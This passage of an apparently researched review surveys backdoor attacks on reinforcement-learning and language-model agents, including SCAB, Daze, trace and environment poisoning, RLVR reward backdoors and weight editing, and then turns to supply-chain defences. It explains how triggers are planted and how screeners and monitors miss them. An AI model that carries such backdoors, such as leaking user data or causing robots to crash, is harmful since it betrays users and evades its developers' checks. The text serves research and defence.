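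The simulator discards the backdoor action during training, so a robot can learn to accelerate whenever it sees the trigger without ever crashing as a result. After deployment, nothing intercepts the command, and the robot accelerates. SCAB's concessions have to outweigh what the victim loses by complying, but Daze has almost no such loss to offset, however harmful the chosen action would be in reality.

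Mohammadi and colleagues noted that an attacker who controls only transitions may be unable to make a target policy the best one in the game's own states. Adding new states also lets Daze avoid this limit, because it can leave the original states unchanged and control what the victim's actions do in the new ones.

### What the theorems guarantee

Daze depends on random action being a bad idea. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if it does better in every state than a single random move would:

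$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim U(A)}\left[\,Q_\pi(s,a')\,\right] \quad \text{for every state } s$$

They assume that for any unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one that earns more from every state, so random action is never optimal.

The assumption does not strictly hold even in Pong. Once the deciding ball has passed the paddle, every action has the same value, so no policy can do better than random moves. Rathbun and colleagues accept that real tasks may contain such states, but argue that the attack should still work as long as a dazed victim can go on to reach states where random moves reduce its reward. This argument is convincing except when the trigger appears at the very end of a game. The victim then loses no reward by ignoring it, but the attacker also has little left to gain.

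Under the assumption, they prove two theorems:

1. Any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the backdoor action in every triggered state.
2. Any such policy is also optimal in the real task whenever the trigger is absent.

The proof compares the tampered simulator with an imaginary harmless one that shows the same marks but leaves a dazed victim in control of its moves. The marks in the harmless version change only how things look, so the best possible return is the same as in the real task. The best possible return in the tampered simulator can't be higher, because a victim in the harmless version could reproduce anything that happens in the tampered one by moving at random when dazed.

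It doesn't offer less either. A victim that plays the real task perfectly and obeys every trigger is never dazed, so it earns the full amount. A victim that sometimes ignores a trigger has to make random moves, which by assumption reduce what it earns, so its policy can't be optimal. This proves the first theorem. The second follows because an optimal victim is never dazed and in effect faces only the real task.

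### From optimal policies to trained ones

Training rarely finds an optimal policy, and the theorems don't cover policies that are good but not optimal. In the invented Pong example, a poisoning rate of 0.3% means about three triggers in 1,000 steps, and a victim that ignored them all would lose about 0.9 points. It could come close to the best possible return without having a backdoor. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a real victim learns the backdoor.

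The length of the punishment mattered a great deal. In tasks with continuous actions, the simulator dazes the victim for longer the further its action is from the target. With a "daze factor" of 8, an action at a distance of 1 from the target causes eight random steps, and one at a distance of 0.25 causes two. This guides the victim toward the target, because each move closer shortens the punishment. SCAB's supplied agent gives no such guidance, since an incomplete response earns nothing.

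In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Rathbun and colleagues varied the daze factor at a poisoning rate of 1%. Trigger success rose from 40.3% at a factor of 1 to 69.9% at 4, 92.4% at 8 and 95.6% at 16. But at a factor of 8, success fell from 94.1% to 85.8% when the poisoning rate, which sets how often triggers appear, rose from 0.5% to 2%. With both at their highest settings, the clean return dropped by about a third.

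The attack's success also depends on the victim's learning algorithm. Victims trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, obeyed 99.5% to 100% of triggers in three simulated robot tasks, more than those trained with PPO. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the attack works better with TD3 because TD3 learns from the estimated value of the next state, so the low value of a dazed state directly lowers the value of the action that led to it. But DQN learns in a similar way, and victims trained with it obeyed only 74.1% of triggers in Breakout at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points, compared with 97.6% for PPO. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the DQN victims obeyed 90.1%.

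### Success and clean performance

Rathbun and colleagues ran their main experiments on PPO victims and averaged the results over five training runs per task. The first three tasks use simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, the next two are custom robot tasks, and the last four are Atari games. The final column gives the share of training steps on which the victim was dazed.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Trigger success | Clean return with backdoor | Clean return without attack | Dazed steps |
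|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 1% | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | 1% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |
| Intersection | 1% | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 | 2.3% |
| Waiter | 1% | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 | 1.7% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 | 0.12% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 99.9% | 479.8 | 380.4 | 0.23% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 99.4% | 591.8 | 628.7 | 0.18% |
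| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 | 0.19% |

The Atari victims must have learned the backdoor early. Each ignored trigger causes about eight dazed steps, so a victim that ignored every trigger would have been dazed for about 2.4% of its training. The shares of training that the victims actually spent dazed imply that they obeyed roughly nine in ten triggers over the whole run, including the beginning.

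In the MuJoCo tasks and Atari games, the differences in clean return are mostly no larger than ordinary variation between training runs. In Hopper, for example, another set of five runs at the same settings averaged a clean return of 1,926.3, below the unpoisoned figure rather than above it.

The attack was less stealthy in the two custom robot tasks. In Intersection, the backdoored agents' return was only 5% lower than the clean agents', but clean agents varied so little that this gap was more than five standard deviations. In Waiter, the return was 11% lower, or about 2.5 standard deviations. A developer could notice the drop only by training agents in another simulator for comparison, because every agent trained in the malicious one is exposed to the attack.

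The MuJoCo results provide little evidence about how an attacker would deliver the trigger. The trigger in those tasks was an extra number attached to the robot's state, so an attacker would need write access to the robot's sensor data after deployment. In the Atari games, the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard. Only the two custom tasks used a trigger that someone could place in a room.

These environments are also the best test of the claim that Daze works for any task, but the test is incomplete because Rathbun and colleagues built the environments themselves and chose a harmful action for each. The maker of a general-purpose simulator would have to choose the trigger and the action before knowing what robot the developer will train or what its actions do.

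### Attacks on real robots

In the Intersection task, a small wheeled robot waits for another to cross a junction before crossing itself. In the Waiter task, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both robots sense their surroundings with a depth camera. The trigger is a plus-shaped object, which Rathbun and colleagues cut from foam and hung from the ceiling. During training, the simulator varied the trigger's size and position slightly so that the victim would still recognize it in the real world.

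The backdoor carried over to the real robots, in rooms built to resemble the simulated ones. In one video, the wheeled robot begins to stop for the other robot, but drives into it after seeing the trigger. The second robot turns sharply left, hits a wall and drops the ball. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of videos and of speeds recorded over two runs per task, so it doesn't show how often the backdoor would work on real robots.

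Rathbun and colleagues describe this as, to the best of their knowledge, the first reinforcement-learning backdoor to trigger harmful behaviour in real robots. By date of publication, it wasn't the first. Their paper came out in February 2026, a month after *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research. Neither paper cites the other. Rathbun and colleagues may well have finished their experiments first, since their work had to pass review for the ICLR 2026 conference.

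Huang and colleagues' evidence is stronger on one point, because they measured success rates on the robot itself. Their TurtleBot3 has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the trigger is a printed patch on the floor. The robot also has a laser sensor whose distance readings the attacker can't influence, so the same patch appears with different readings each time. A backdoor learned from one fixed patch may therefore fail to activate.

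Their attack, DGBA, trains the victim on many variants of the patch, which it produces with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It adds them to the 5% of training steps whose outcomes differed most from what the value network predicted. These are the results on the real robot with PPO:

| Attack | Reached the goal without trigger | Obeyed the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
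| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

BadRL is an earlier attack that also poisons only the most influential steps. The low success rates for SleeperNets and TrojDRL suggest that success in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one. They did not test Daze.

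DGBA needs more access than its stated threat model allows. Under that model, the attacker can only add triggers to a small part of the training images. But the method starts from a trained policy and repeatedly adjusts the network towards the target commands using an extra training objective, which requires control of the training. The maker of a simulator doesn't have that control, so the two papers demonstrate different threats. Adjusting the network directly may also explain part of DGBA's lead over attacks that work through rewards.

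Researchers have also put backdoors into industrial robot arms, though not through reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, trained policies to copy about fifty human demonstrations, five of which they had tampered with. When the arm saw the trigger, an everyday workshop object, it dropped the part it was lifting. The attack worked in 8 to 10 out of 10 attempts on each of two arms and two tasks. With so few attempts, a result of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The arm's controller treats the drop as a legitimate movement because it stays within all the limits on speed and force.

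### A library that re-implants the backdoor

In TrojanentRL, by Vyas and colleagues, the attacker replaces a training library's rollout buffer with one that contains a trigger detector. On a small share of steps, the trigger appears as a white patch in the corner of the image. The buffer then changes the record so that the target action seems to have earned a high reward. The attack resembles TrojDRL, except that the tampering happens inside a downloaded component and the attacker never touches the developer's own code.

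The tests used six Atari games, with 150 episodes per game. Clean performance here means the victim's return as a percentage of an untampered agent's return.

| Game | Clean performance | Trigger success | Loss of return under trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 29.9% | 40.8% |
| Q\*bert | 89.5% | 31.3% | 70.9% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 23.5% | 77.9% |
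| Seaquest | 75.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 100% | 92.2% |

The attacker gains reliable control in only three of the games. Breakout usually has four actions, so a victim that acted at random after the trigger would pick the target action about 25% of the time, not much less than the 29.9% in the table. The trigger still does damage in the other three games. In Space Invaders, the victim loses more than three quarters of its return, even though it mostly takes actions other than the target. An attacker could use this trigger for sabotage, but not to make the victim reliably take a specific action.

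TrojDRL failed in the same three games when Vyas and colleagues ran it, with success rates of 27% to 33%. Rathbun and colleagues, however, report success rates of 88.2% in Q\*bert and 98.5% in Breakout for a version of TrojDRL that also overwrites the victim's actions. They showed the trigger on 0.3% of steps, whereas TrojanentRL poisoned at most 0.025%. More frequent poisoning might therefore make the tampered buffer more effective, but also easier to notice.

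The abstract says the backdoor survives full retraining. Vyas and colleagues argue for this but don't test it separately. Their experiments already show what training from scratch with the tampered buffer produces, so retraining in Breakout would presumably produce another weak backdoor. Fine-tuning is less certain to restore a backdoor that the developer has removed, because a short run may contain too few poisoned steps. The claim no longer applies once the developer switches to a clean library.

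### Editing the finished network

In InfrectroRL, Vyas and colleagues' second attack, the attacker edits some of a trained agent's weights. This requires no further training or training data and takes minutes of computing time instead of hours or days.

The edit turns one neuron in each layer into a switch. The neuron in the first layer responds only to the few image pixels that will hold the trigger. The attacker sets those pixels to the values that activate the neuron most, then adjusts the neuron so that only a near-perfect match activates it.

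In an invented example, the trigger is four pixels in the order white, black, white, black, with white as 1 and black as 0. The neuron's weights for them are 5, −5, 5 and −5, and it subtracts 9.9 from the total, so the trigger gives $5 + 5 - 9.9 = 0.1$. If one white pixel is just 5% darker, the total is −0.15, and the neuron outputs zero, as it does for any negative total. In ordinary play, it almost always outputs zero. When it does fire, the switch neurons in later layers amplify the signal until the target action outweighs all others.

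The results are more uniform than TrojanentRL's:

| Game | Clean performance | Trigger success | Loss of return under trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Q\*bert | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 100% | 73.4% |
| Seaquest | 87.3% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Beam Rider | 94.4% | 100% | 75.6% |

The main cost to the attacker is that the converted neurons no longer do their old job. Vyas and colleagues prove that, without the trigger, the edited network performs exactly like the original with those neurons removed. They also derive an upper limit on how much return this can cost:

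$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \;\le\; 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted return, $\pi_p$ is the policy without the neurons, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The number $\delta$ measures how much removing the neurons changes which states come next, $B$ measures how strongly the network depended on the affected input, and $\sigma$ measures how much randomness the policy adds to its actions.

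The limit is too loose to guarantee stealth. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\delta$ of only 0.01, the first term alone allows a loss of $198\,r_{\max}$, and no two policies can differ by more than $200\,r_{\max}$ if rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. The theorem also covers a small, fully connected network with continuous actions, whereas Atari agents choose from a short list of actions and usually have convolutional layers. Measured clean performance is better evidence, and it fell by 13% to 15% in Q\*bert and Seaquest.

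InfrectroRL also got past two published methods for removing backdoors, in all three games where Vyas and colleagues tried them.

### From legal moves to edited weights

These attacks differ in how far they depart from honest interaction. In SCAB, every move is legal and the training data are accurate. In Daze, the rewards are genuine, but the simulator adds marks to some of the victim's observations and sometimes carries out a different action from the one it received. In TrojanentRL, the training data are false, and in InfrectroRL, the backdoor doesn't come from training at all.

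| Route | Example | Trigger success in experiments | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | SCAB | 34% to 91% in its main PPO tests | Game records in which the opponent repeatedly loses after the same exchange, and the opponent's program |
| Altered dynamics | Daze | 92% to 99.9% with PPO | Steps on which the movement doesn't match the command, and the simulator's code |
| Tampered code | TrojanentRL | 23% to 100% | Stored rewards or images that differ from what the environment returned, and code that differs from the official release |
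| Edited weights | InfrectroRL | 99% to 100% | A file that differs from the original, and neurons that ignore almost the whole image |

Attacks that depart further from honest interaction aren't reliably more effective. Daze beat TrojanentRL in both games that the two papers share, although Daze's attacker can't alter the rewards. Attacks that depart further do tend to leave evidence that is easier to interpret. A stored reward of 1 is plainly wrong if the environment returned 0, whereas an opponent that loses two points after standing still may just be playing badly, and a developer would need many games to see the pattern.

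Daze lies between these extremes. Developers often add random noise to a simulated robot's movements and camera images so that the robot will cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues point out that Daze's random moves and marks could both pass for this noise, so a single mismatch between command and movement is weak evidence of an attack. Mismatches reveal the attack when they follow one particular mark and stop when the agent takes one particular action.

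Some of this evidence helps only developers who have something to compare it with. A developer can easily detect an edited file by comparing it with the original, but may not know the original exists if they downloaded the edited file under a deceptively similar name.

*Adversarial backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) describes a further attack, InfRLhammer, which changes a cleanly trained agent while it is running. It uses Rowhammer, which reads certain rows of a computer's memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The library, simulator and stored weights can all be clean, because the attack alters only the copy of the network in memory. Reloading the agent from its file would normally erase that copy and the evidence of the attack.

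## Are language-model agents exposed to the same kind of attack?

Outside suppliers can plant backdoors in agents built on language models, but nobody seems to have done so through legal interaction alone, as SCAB does. In most published attacks, the model learns to imitate poisoned examples. In the few that work through rewards or user feedback, the attacker writes the training tasks, the reward or the ratings.

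### How language-model agents train

A language-model agent reads text, such as a user's request, a web page or a software tool's output, and writes its next action, such as a click or a command to another tool. Developers further train a general language model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives no reward and learns to copy recorded examples of tasks, called traces, including any harmful actions they contain. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself and a grader scores the results.

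A common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task $G$ times and compares the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task.

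SCAB needs a victim that learns from rewards, so an attack through supervised fine-tuning is weak evidence that SCAB would work on a language model.

### Who builds the training environments?

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research institute Epoch AI. They describe an environment as the actions an agent can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, and a task as an instruction plus a grader. In one example, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on a copy of Airbnb's website, and the grader checks its answer.

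The largest labs appear to routinely buy environments from outside companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counted more than 35 companies that sell them. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

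This is much better evidence of reliance on outside parts than the Hugging Face download count that Liu and colleagues cite for SCAB. But it doesn't show what share of training happens in bought environments, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs were building substantially more of their own.

Suppliers often sell the environment and its tasks together, so many also write the grader. This gives them control over the reward, which the makers of Daze's simulator and SCAB's supplied agent don't have.

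An attacker might also break into an honest supplier. Nolan (2026) reported such a breach in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor sells training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the attackers got in through LiteLLM, which is third-party software. The breach may have exposed data, but Nolan doesn't report that anyone altered training material.

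### Three ways to poison an agent's traces

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed study of this supply chain in *Malice in Agentland*. They divide the chain into choosing a base model, gathering traces and fine-tuning, and test three places where an attacker could enter. In the main experiments, the backdoor makes the agent send the user's personal details or current goal to the attacker's server. They used τ-Bench, in which an agent uses software tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites.

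In the first attack, the attacker supplies some of the traces. Each poisoned trace contains innocent-looking text, such as a privacy notice, followed by the leak. In the second, the attacker supplies a base model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.

The third attack is the closest to SCAB, because the attacker never edits the training data directly. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model explore websites and tools, then train a smaller model on its traces. The attacker controls one of those pages or tools and hides instructions in it. When the teacher follows them, the traces record its mistake, and the smaller model learns to copy it.

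All three attacks plant the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. These are some of the results for the first and third:

| Attack | Benchmark | Poisoned share | Trigger success | Tasks completed | Tasks completed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Poisoned traces | WebArena | 25% | 100% | 17.0% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench | 5% | 100% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
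| Poisoned environment | WebArena | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

An attacker needs to poison only a small number of traces. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. In WebArena, 454 poisoned samples out of about 45,000 were enough for a 99% success rate.

A developer who compared a poisoned agent with the untrained model would see a large improvement. A fairer baseline is the agent fine-tuned on clean traces, which completed 41.7% of τ-Bench tasks. Agents fine-tuned with 5%, 25% and 50% poisoned traces completed 35.4%, 36.5% and 39.1%, respectively. These differences may well be due to chance, because the largest is only about 1.7 standard errors and the gap shrinks as the poisoning increases.

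In the second attack, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean traces. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and 100% of the time in WebArena. However, the attacker had poisoned the base models at very high rates (50% and 25%), and fine-tuning might more easily remove a backdoor planted at a lower rate.

The backdoor from the poisoned environment is less hidden because its trigger is the same set of instructions that fooled the teacher. Those instructions alone worked on the smaller model 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena. Training raised these rates to 100% and 92%, so it mostly strengthened an existing weakness.

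Boisvert and colleagues also tested several defences. Four models that screen data for harmful content detected at most 8% of the traces from the first attack, and one of them also flagged half of the clean τ-Bench traces. Screening worked best against the poisoned web environment, where a model called AprielGuard detected 69% of the bad samples with no false alarms. About 380 bad samples would still have remained, more than the 225 at which the first attack began to have any effect. Two models, including one of the four screeners, were used to monitor the finished agent as it worked, but they reduced the attacks' success little or not at all. A method that looks for unusual activity inside the neural network detected every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

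### Reinforcement learning after the backdoor is in place

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so Boisvert and colleagues tested whether this would remove the backdoor. They trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its task completion rose from 35.4% to 45.3% after three rounds, while trigger success stayed at 99.6%.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Kerkoporta* that backdoors in agents that write software also survive reinforcement learning. Their attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning, then uses reinforcement learning (GRPO) to repair the damage to ordinary performance before publishing the model. The smaller of their two models solved 42.9% of the problems in a standard bug-fixing test before the attack, 38.1% after fine-tuning and 40.9% after GRPO. Trigger success rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model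 also kept its backdoor, but its bug-fixing score didn't recover (54.3%, then 47.4%, then 47.3%) unless the researchers left out attempts that ran out of time.

The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the agents didn't carry out the backdoor action and the grader couldn't penalize it. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that grading each step as well as the outcome might help, but this could only work if the trigger appeared during training.

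They also call their reliance on supervised fine-tuning "only an apparent limitation", since later reinforcement learning is unlikely to remove the backdoor. This is a good argument that a backdoor would last, but it doesn't address whether reinforcement learning could plant one.

### Planting a backdoor through rewards

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor in a language model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics, science or coding problems. The attacker adds about 200 poisoned tasks to the training set without changing the checking program. Each one combines a checkable problem with a harmful request, and its instructions make the response end before the answer if the model refuses the request. A model that refuses therefore earns no reward, but one that complies can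 earn it by answering the problem correctly. The instructions also serve as the backdoor's trigger.

On average across three kinds of task, the five models gave harmful responses to 69% of triggered requests, up from 14% before training. The abstract reports a 73% loss of safety, which is hard to reconcile with this 55-percentage-point rise. The models performed about as well on ordinary problems as they did after clean training.

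Supervised fine-tuning needed fewer examples to plant a backdoor, but the backdoor learned from rewards generalized better to other kinds of requests. With 200 poisoned examples each, the fine-tuned model complied with 79% of requests of a familiar kind and the reward-trained model with 69%. On two tests of harmful agent tasks and risky code, the fine-tuned model complied with 39% of requests and the reward-trained model with 82%. Each poisoned task was a single prompt with a single response, so learning the backdoor didn't involve interacting with anyone.

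Like SCAB, Guo and colleagues' attack centers on giving the victim a real reward only if it does what the attacker wants. But their attacker writes the task and so decides in advance what will earn the reward, whereas SCAB's supplied agent has to produce the reward through its own play.

Other attackers change the reward. In *MirageBackdoor* (2026), the attacker first fine-tunes the model and then runs GRPO with a custom reward that favors the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. The seller of an environment could attempt something similar through a faulty grader. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of five benchmarks for command-line agents, in which many of the graders gave full marks to agents that hadn't done the task. A customer would therefore struggle to tell a deliberate flaw from an accidental one.

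An ordinary user may be able to influence a model just by writing prompts and voting responses up or down, an attack that Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied in *LLM Hypnosis*. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one. When the developer later trains on the votes, the model begins to assert the falsehood in other conversations. The same method can make the model more likely to write insecure code.

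Of the attacks studied on language models, this one comes closest to legitimate interaction, since every user may vote. However, the votes are the training signal, so the attacker sets part of the reward directly. The attack also has no separate trigger. In the experiment on invented facts, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, a share that one user of a popular service would struggle to reach.

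### How these attacks compare with SCAB

| Attack | Who acts | Training that plants the backdoor | Control over the reward | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAB | An opponent or teammate | Reinforcement learning | None, except through legal moves | Conduct |
| Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned traces | A data supplier | Supervised fine-tuning | No reward involved | Content |
| Boisvert and colleagues, base model | A model supplier | Supervised fine-tuning | No reward involved | Content |
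| Boisvert and colleagues, environment | The owner of a page or tool | Supervised fine-tuning | No reward involved | Content |
| Syros and colleagues | A model supplier | Supervised fine-tuning | Runs all the training | Content |
| Guo and colleagues | A supplier of tasks | Reinforcement learning | Writes the tasks but not the checker | Content |
| *MirageBackdoor* | Whoever trains the model | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Writes the reward | Content |
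| Hillel and colleagues | An ordinary user | Tuning on users' votes | Casts votes | None |

Content and conduct are harder to separate for language-model agents than in Pong, because everything another party does reaches the model as text. A trigger counts as conduct if it depends on what someone does over several turns, whatever words they use, such as a customer changing an order twice.

Some content triggers come close to this kind of attack. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), the first trigger is a rare phrase in the user's request, and the agent encounters the others in sequence as it moves through the environment. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a shopping agent buys one particular $690 pair of sneakers whenever a user asks for any sneakers, so honest users will trigger the backdoor by accident. Both attacks rely on poisoned training data, so neither shows that a language model would learn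 a backdoor from another party's behaviour.

### What a SCAB-style experiment would need

The experiment needs an agent that trains by reinforcement learning with another party whose behaviour affects the agent's score. For example, a customer-service agent could train with a simulated customer from an outside supplier, while the developer writes the grader. τ-Bench already has simulated customers, but none of Boisvert and colleagues' attacks works through the customer's behaviour.

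Suppose the supplied customer sometimes changes its mind twice, and the backdoor action is to offer a discount when this happens. If the agent offers one, the customer gives clear answers and the task usually succeeds. If the agent doesn't, the customer gives vague answers and the task often fails. The customer must never ask for the discount, or the experiment would only test whether the agent follows instructions.

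In an invented group of eight attempts, two include the discount and both succeed, as do two of the other six. The mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an $A_i$ of 1 and each failure has an $A_i$ of −1. The average $A_i$ is 1 for attempts with the discount and −0.33 for the rest, so GRPO would train the agent to offer the discount.

A supplier has less influence over the agent's reward under a pass-or-fail grader than in Pong. A Pong opponent can concede extra points to make up for a response that loses the agent points, but the customer can only make a task easier or harder. If the grader fails the agent for giving the discount, the agent gets no reward however much the customer cooperates. If the agent already passes nearly every time, cooperation can barely raise its reward, so the customer has to punish non-compliance, as SCAB's supplied teammate does.

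As in Pong, the agent first has to try the backdoor action by chance. If it offers a discount in one attempt out of 1,000, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a discount, compared with 57% if the rate is one in ten.

Self-play could be another setting. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model learns both to write deceptive requests and to respond to them safely, and each side sees only the other's public answer. Replacing the side that writes the requests with a supplied agent would make this setup more like SCAB's games.

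Either experiment would need a cleanly trained agent for comparison, because an agent might offer discounts to indecisive customers anyway. The final test should use new customers who behave the same way but use different wording, and it should not reward the agent for complying.

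## What can a defender check before and during training?

A developer who trains an agent with outside parts can check who made each part, restrict the form it comes in, test how it behaves and limit how much of the training depends on it. Liu and colleagues tried only one defence against SCAB, and it is applied after the victim has learned the backdoor. The case for earlier checks therefore rests mostly on how the attack works, not on experiments.

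In BACKDOORL, the customer receives a finished policy and sees nothing of its training. A developer who trains against a supplied agent, by contrast, has the victim's weights and a record of every observation, reward and move, including the opponent's. However, the developer can't be certain that the supplied agent or the environment is trustworthy.

Common security measures would not detect SCAB because its agent doesn't break into any system, makes only legal moves and doesn't alter the rewards. Strict access control would still stop SleeperNets and Q-Incept by keeping intruders off the training machine, and a program that recalculates each reward would catch the false entries that TrojanentRL writes. Rathbun and colleagues consider reward tampering much easier to detect than Daze because developers can run such checks.

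The checks below differ in what they could catch and in how much evidence supports them.

| Check | What it could catch | Main gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and build records | Altered or substituted files | A malicious original | In use, but few publishers sign |
| Accepting only network weights | Hidden code, and SCAB as published | A network that has learned the same behaviour | Tests of file formats, none of SCAB |
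| Scripted test partners | Sudden concessions | Irregular responses | Inference |
| Searching game records | Bad moves that pay off | Unknown patterns | Inference |
| Replay in a second simulator | Daze | Deliberate randomness | Inference |
| Partners from several suppliers | Backdoors with common triggers | Rare triggers | Inference |
| Certified training | Any tampering with a small share of the data | SCAB affects nearly every episode | Tests on fixed datasets |

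### Signatures and build records

A digital signature lets a developer confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes signing models with Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software. The publisher proves control of an online identity, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file. The signature then goes into a public log that nobody can rewrite. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a library for signing models this way (Google, 2025).

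Checking the publisher's signature would catch someone who edits a trained agent and uploads it again, as in InfrectroRL, because the attacker can't sign as the original publisher. It would also expose a tampered copy of a training library if the official release is signed. In both cases, the developer has to know which publisher to expect, since an attacker can validly sign a file under a similar name.

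A signature doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in SCAB. Meiklejohn and colleagues modelled their proposal on a public log of website certificates, and they stress that an entry in that log doesn't mean a certificate is "good". The entry lets others notice misuse and hold someone accountable.

Build records contain more information than signatures. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for documenting how software was built, and Vyas and colleagues based their map of the reinforcement-learning supply chain on it. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record lists the builder, the instructions, the settings and the other components used. A truthful record for SCAB's agent would include a policy trained to lose and a network trained to recognize the partner's moves, both of which would be hard to explain. However,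 *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that SLSA doesn't cover how a file travels from the builder to the user.

Few developers can rely on either measure yet. Hugging Face offers an older form of signing, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of its models use it. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that users still have to check those signatures manually at download. Publishers may also sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that then works through the unsigned code and templates around the model. Signing the whole package and verifying it each time the model runs blocks that attack.

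Records of which parts went into which agent may not prevent an attack, but they make the cleanup easier. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the developer can use them to tell which agents to withdraw.

### Accepting only network weights

SCAB as published needs a program as well as a network, so a developer could block it by accepting only weights and loading them into network code written in-house. PyTorch has a setting that limits what it loads from a file to arrays of numbers and other simple data.

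Accepting a complete model because its format is advertised as safe would be riskier. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined formats and settings advertised as secure for loading a whole model. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run its own code, some of them in the Keras library's "safe mode". In their survey, such names led users to trust these settings.

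A network with memory could probably do what SCAB's program does. It would need to finish any trigger it starts, recognize the victim's response and concede until it has lost enough. An LSTM can keep track of a sequence of moves, and SCAB's detector is already a small neural network that works from the agent's own observations. In Pong, the network could get the number of points it has lost from the score on the screen. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM to copy a program that switched from winning to losing, so a network can learn at least part of this behaviour. Liu and colleagues leave removing or hiding the program to future work.

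A stricter rule would admit only memoryless networks that see a short window of frames. With ten frames, a four-step trigger and a four-step response both stay in view for only two steps after the response ends. After that, the agent would have no direct sign that a concession is due, although the position of its own paddle might serve as a reminder. The rule would also exclude many honest partners, particularly in games where players must remember what they can no longer see.

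Withholding rewards from supplied agents would cost less, since honest policies can play without them but SCAB's published program couldn't count its losses.

### Testing a supplied agent

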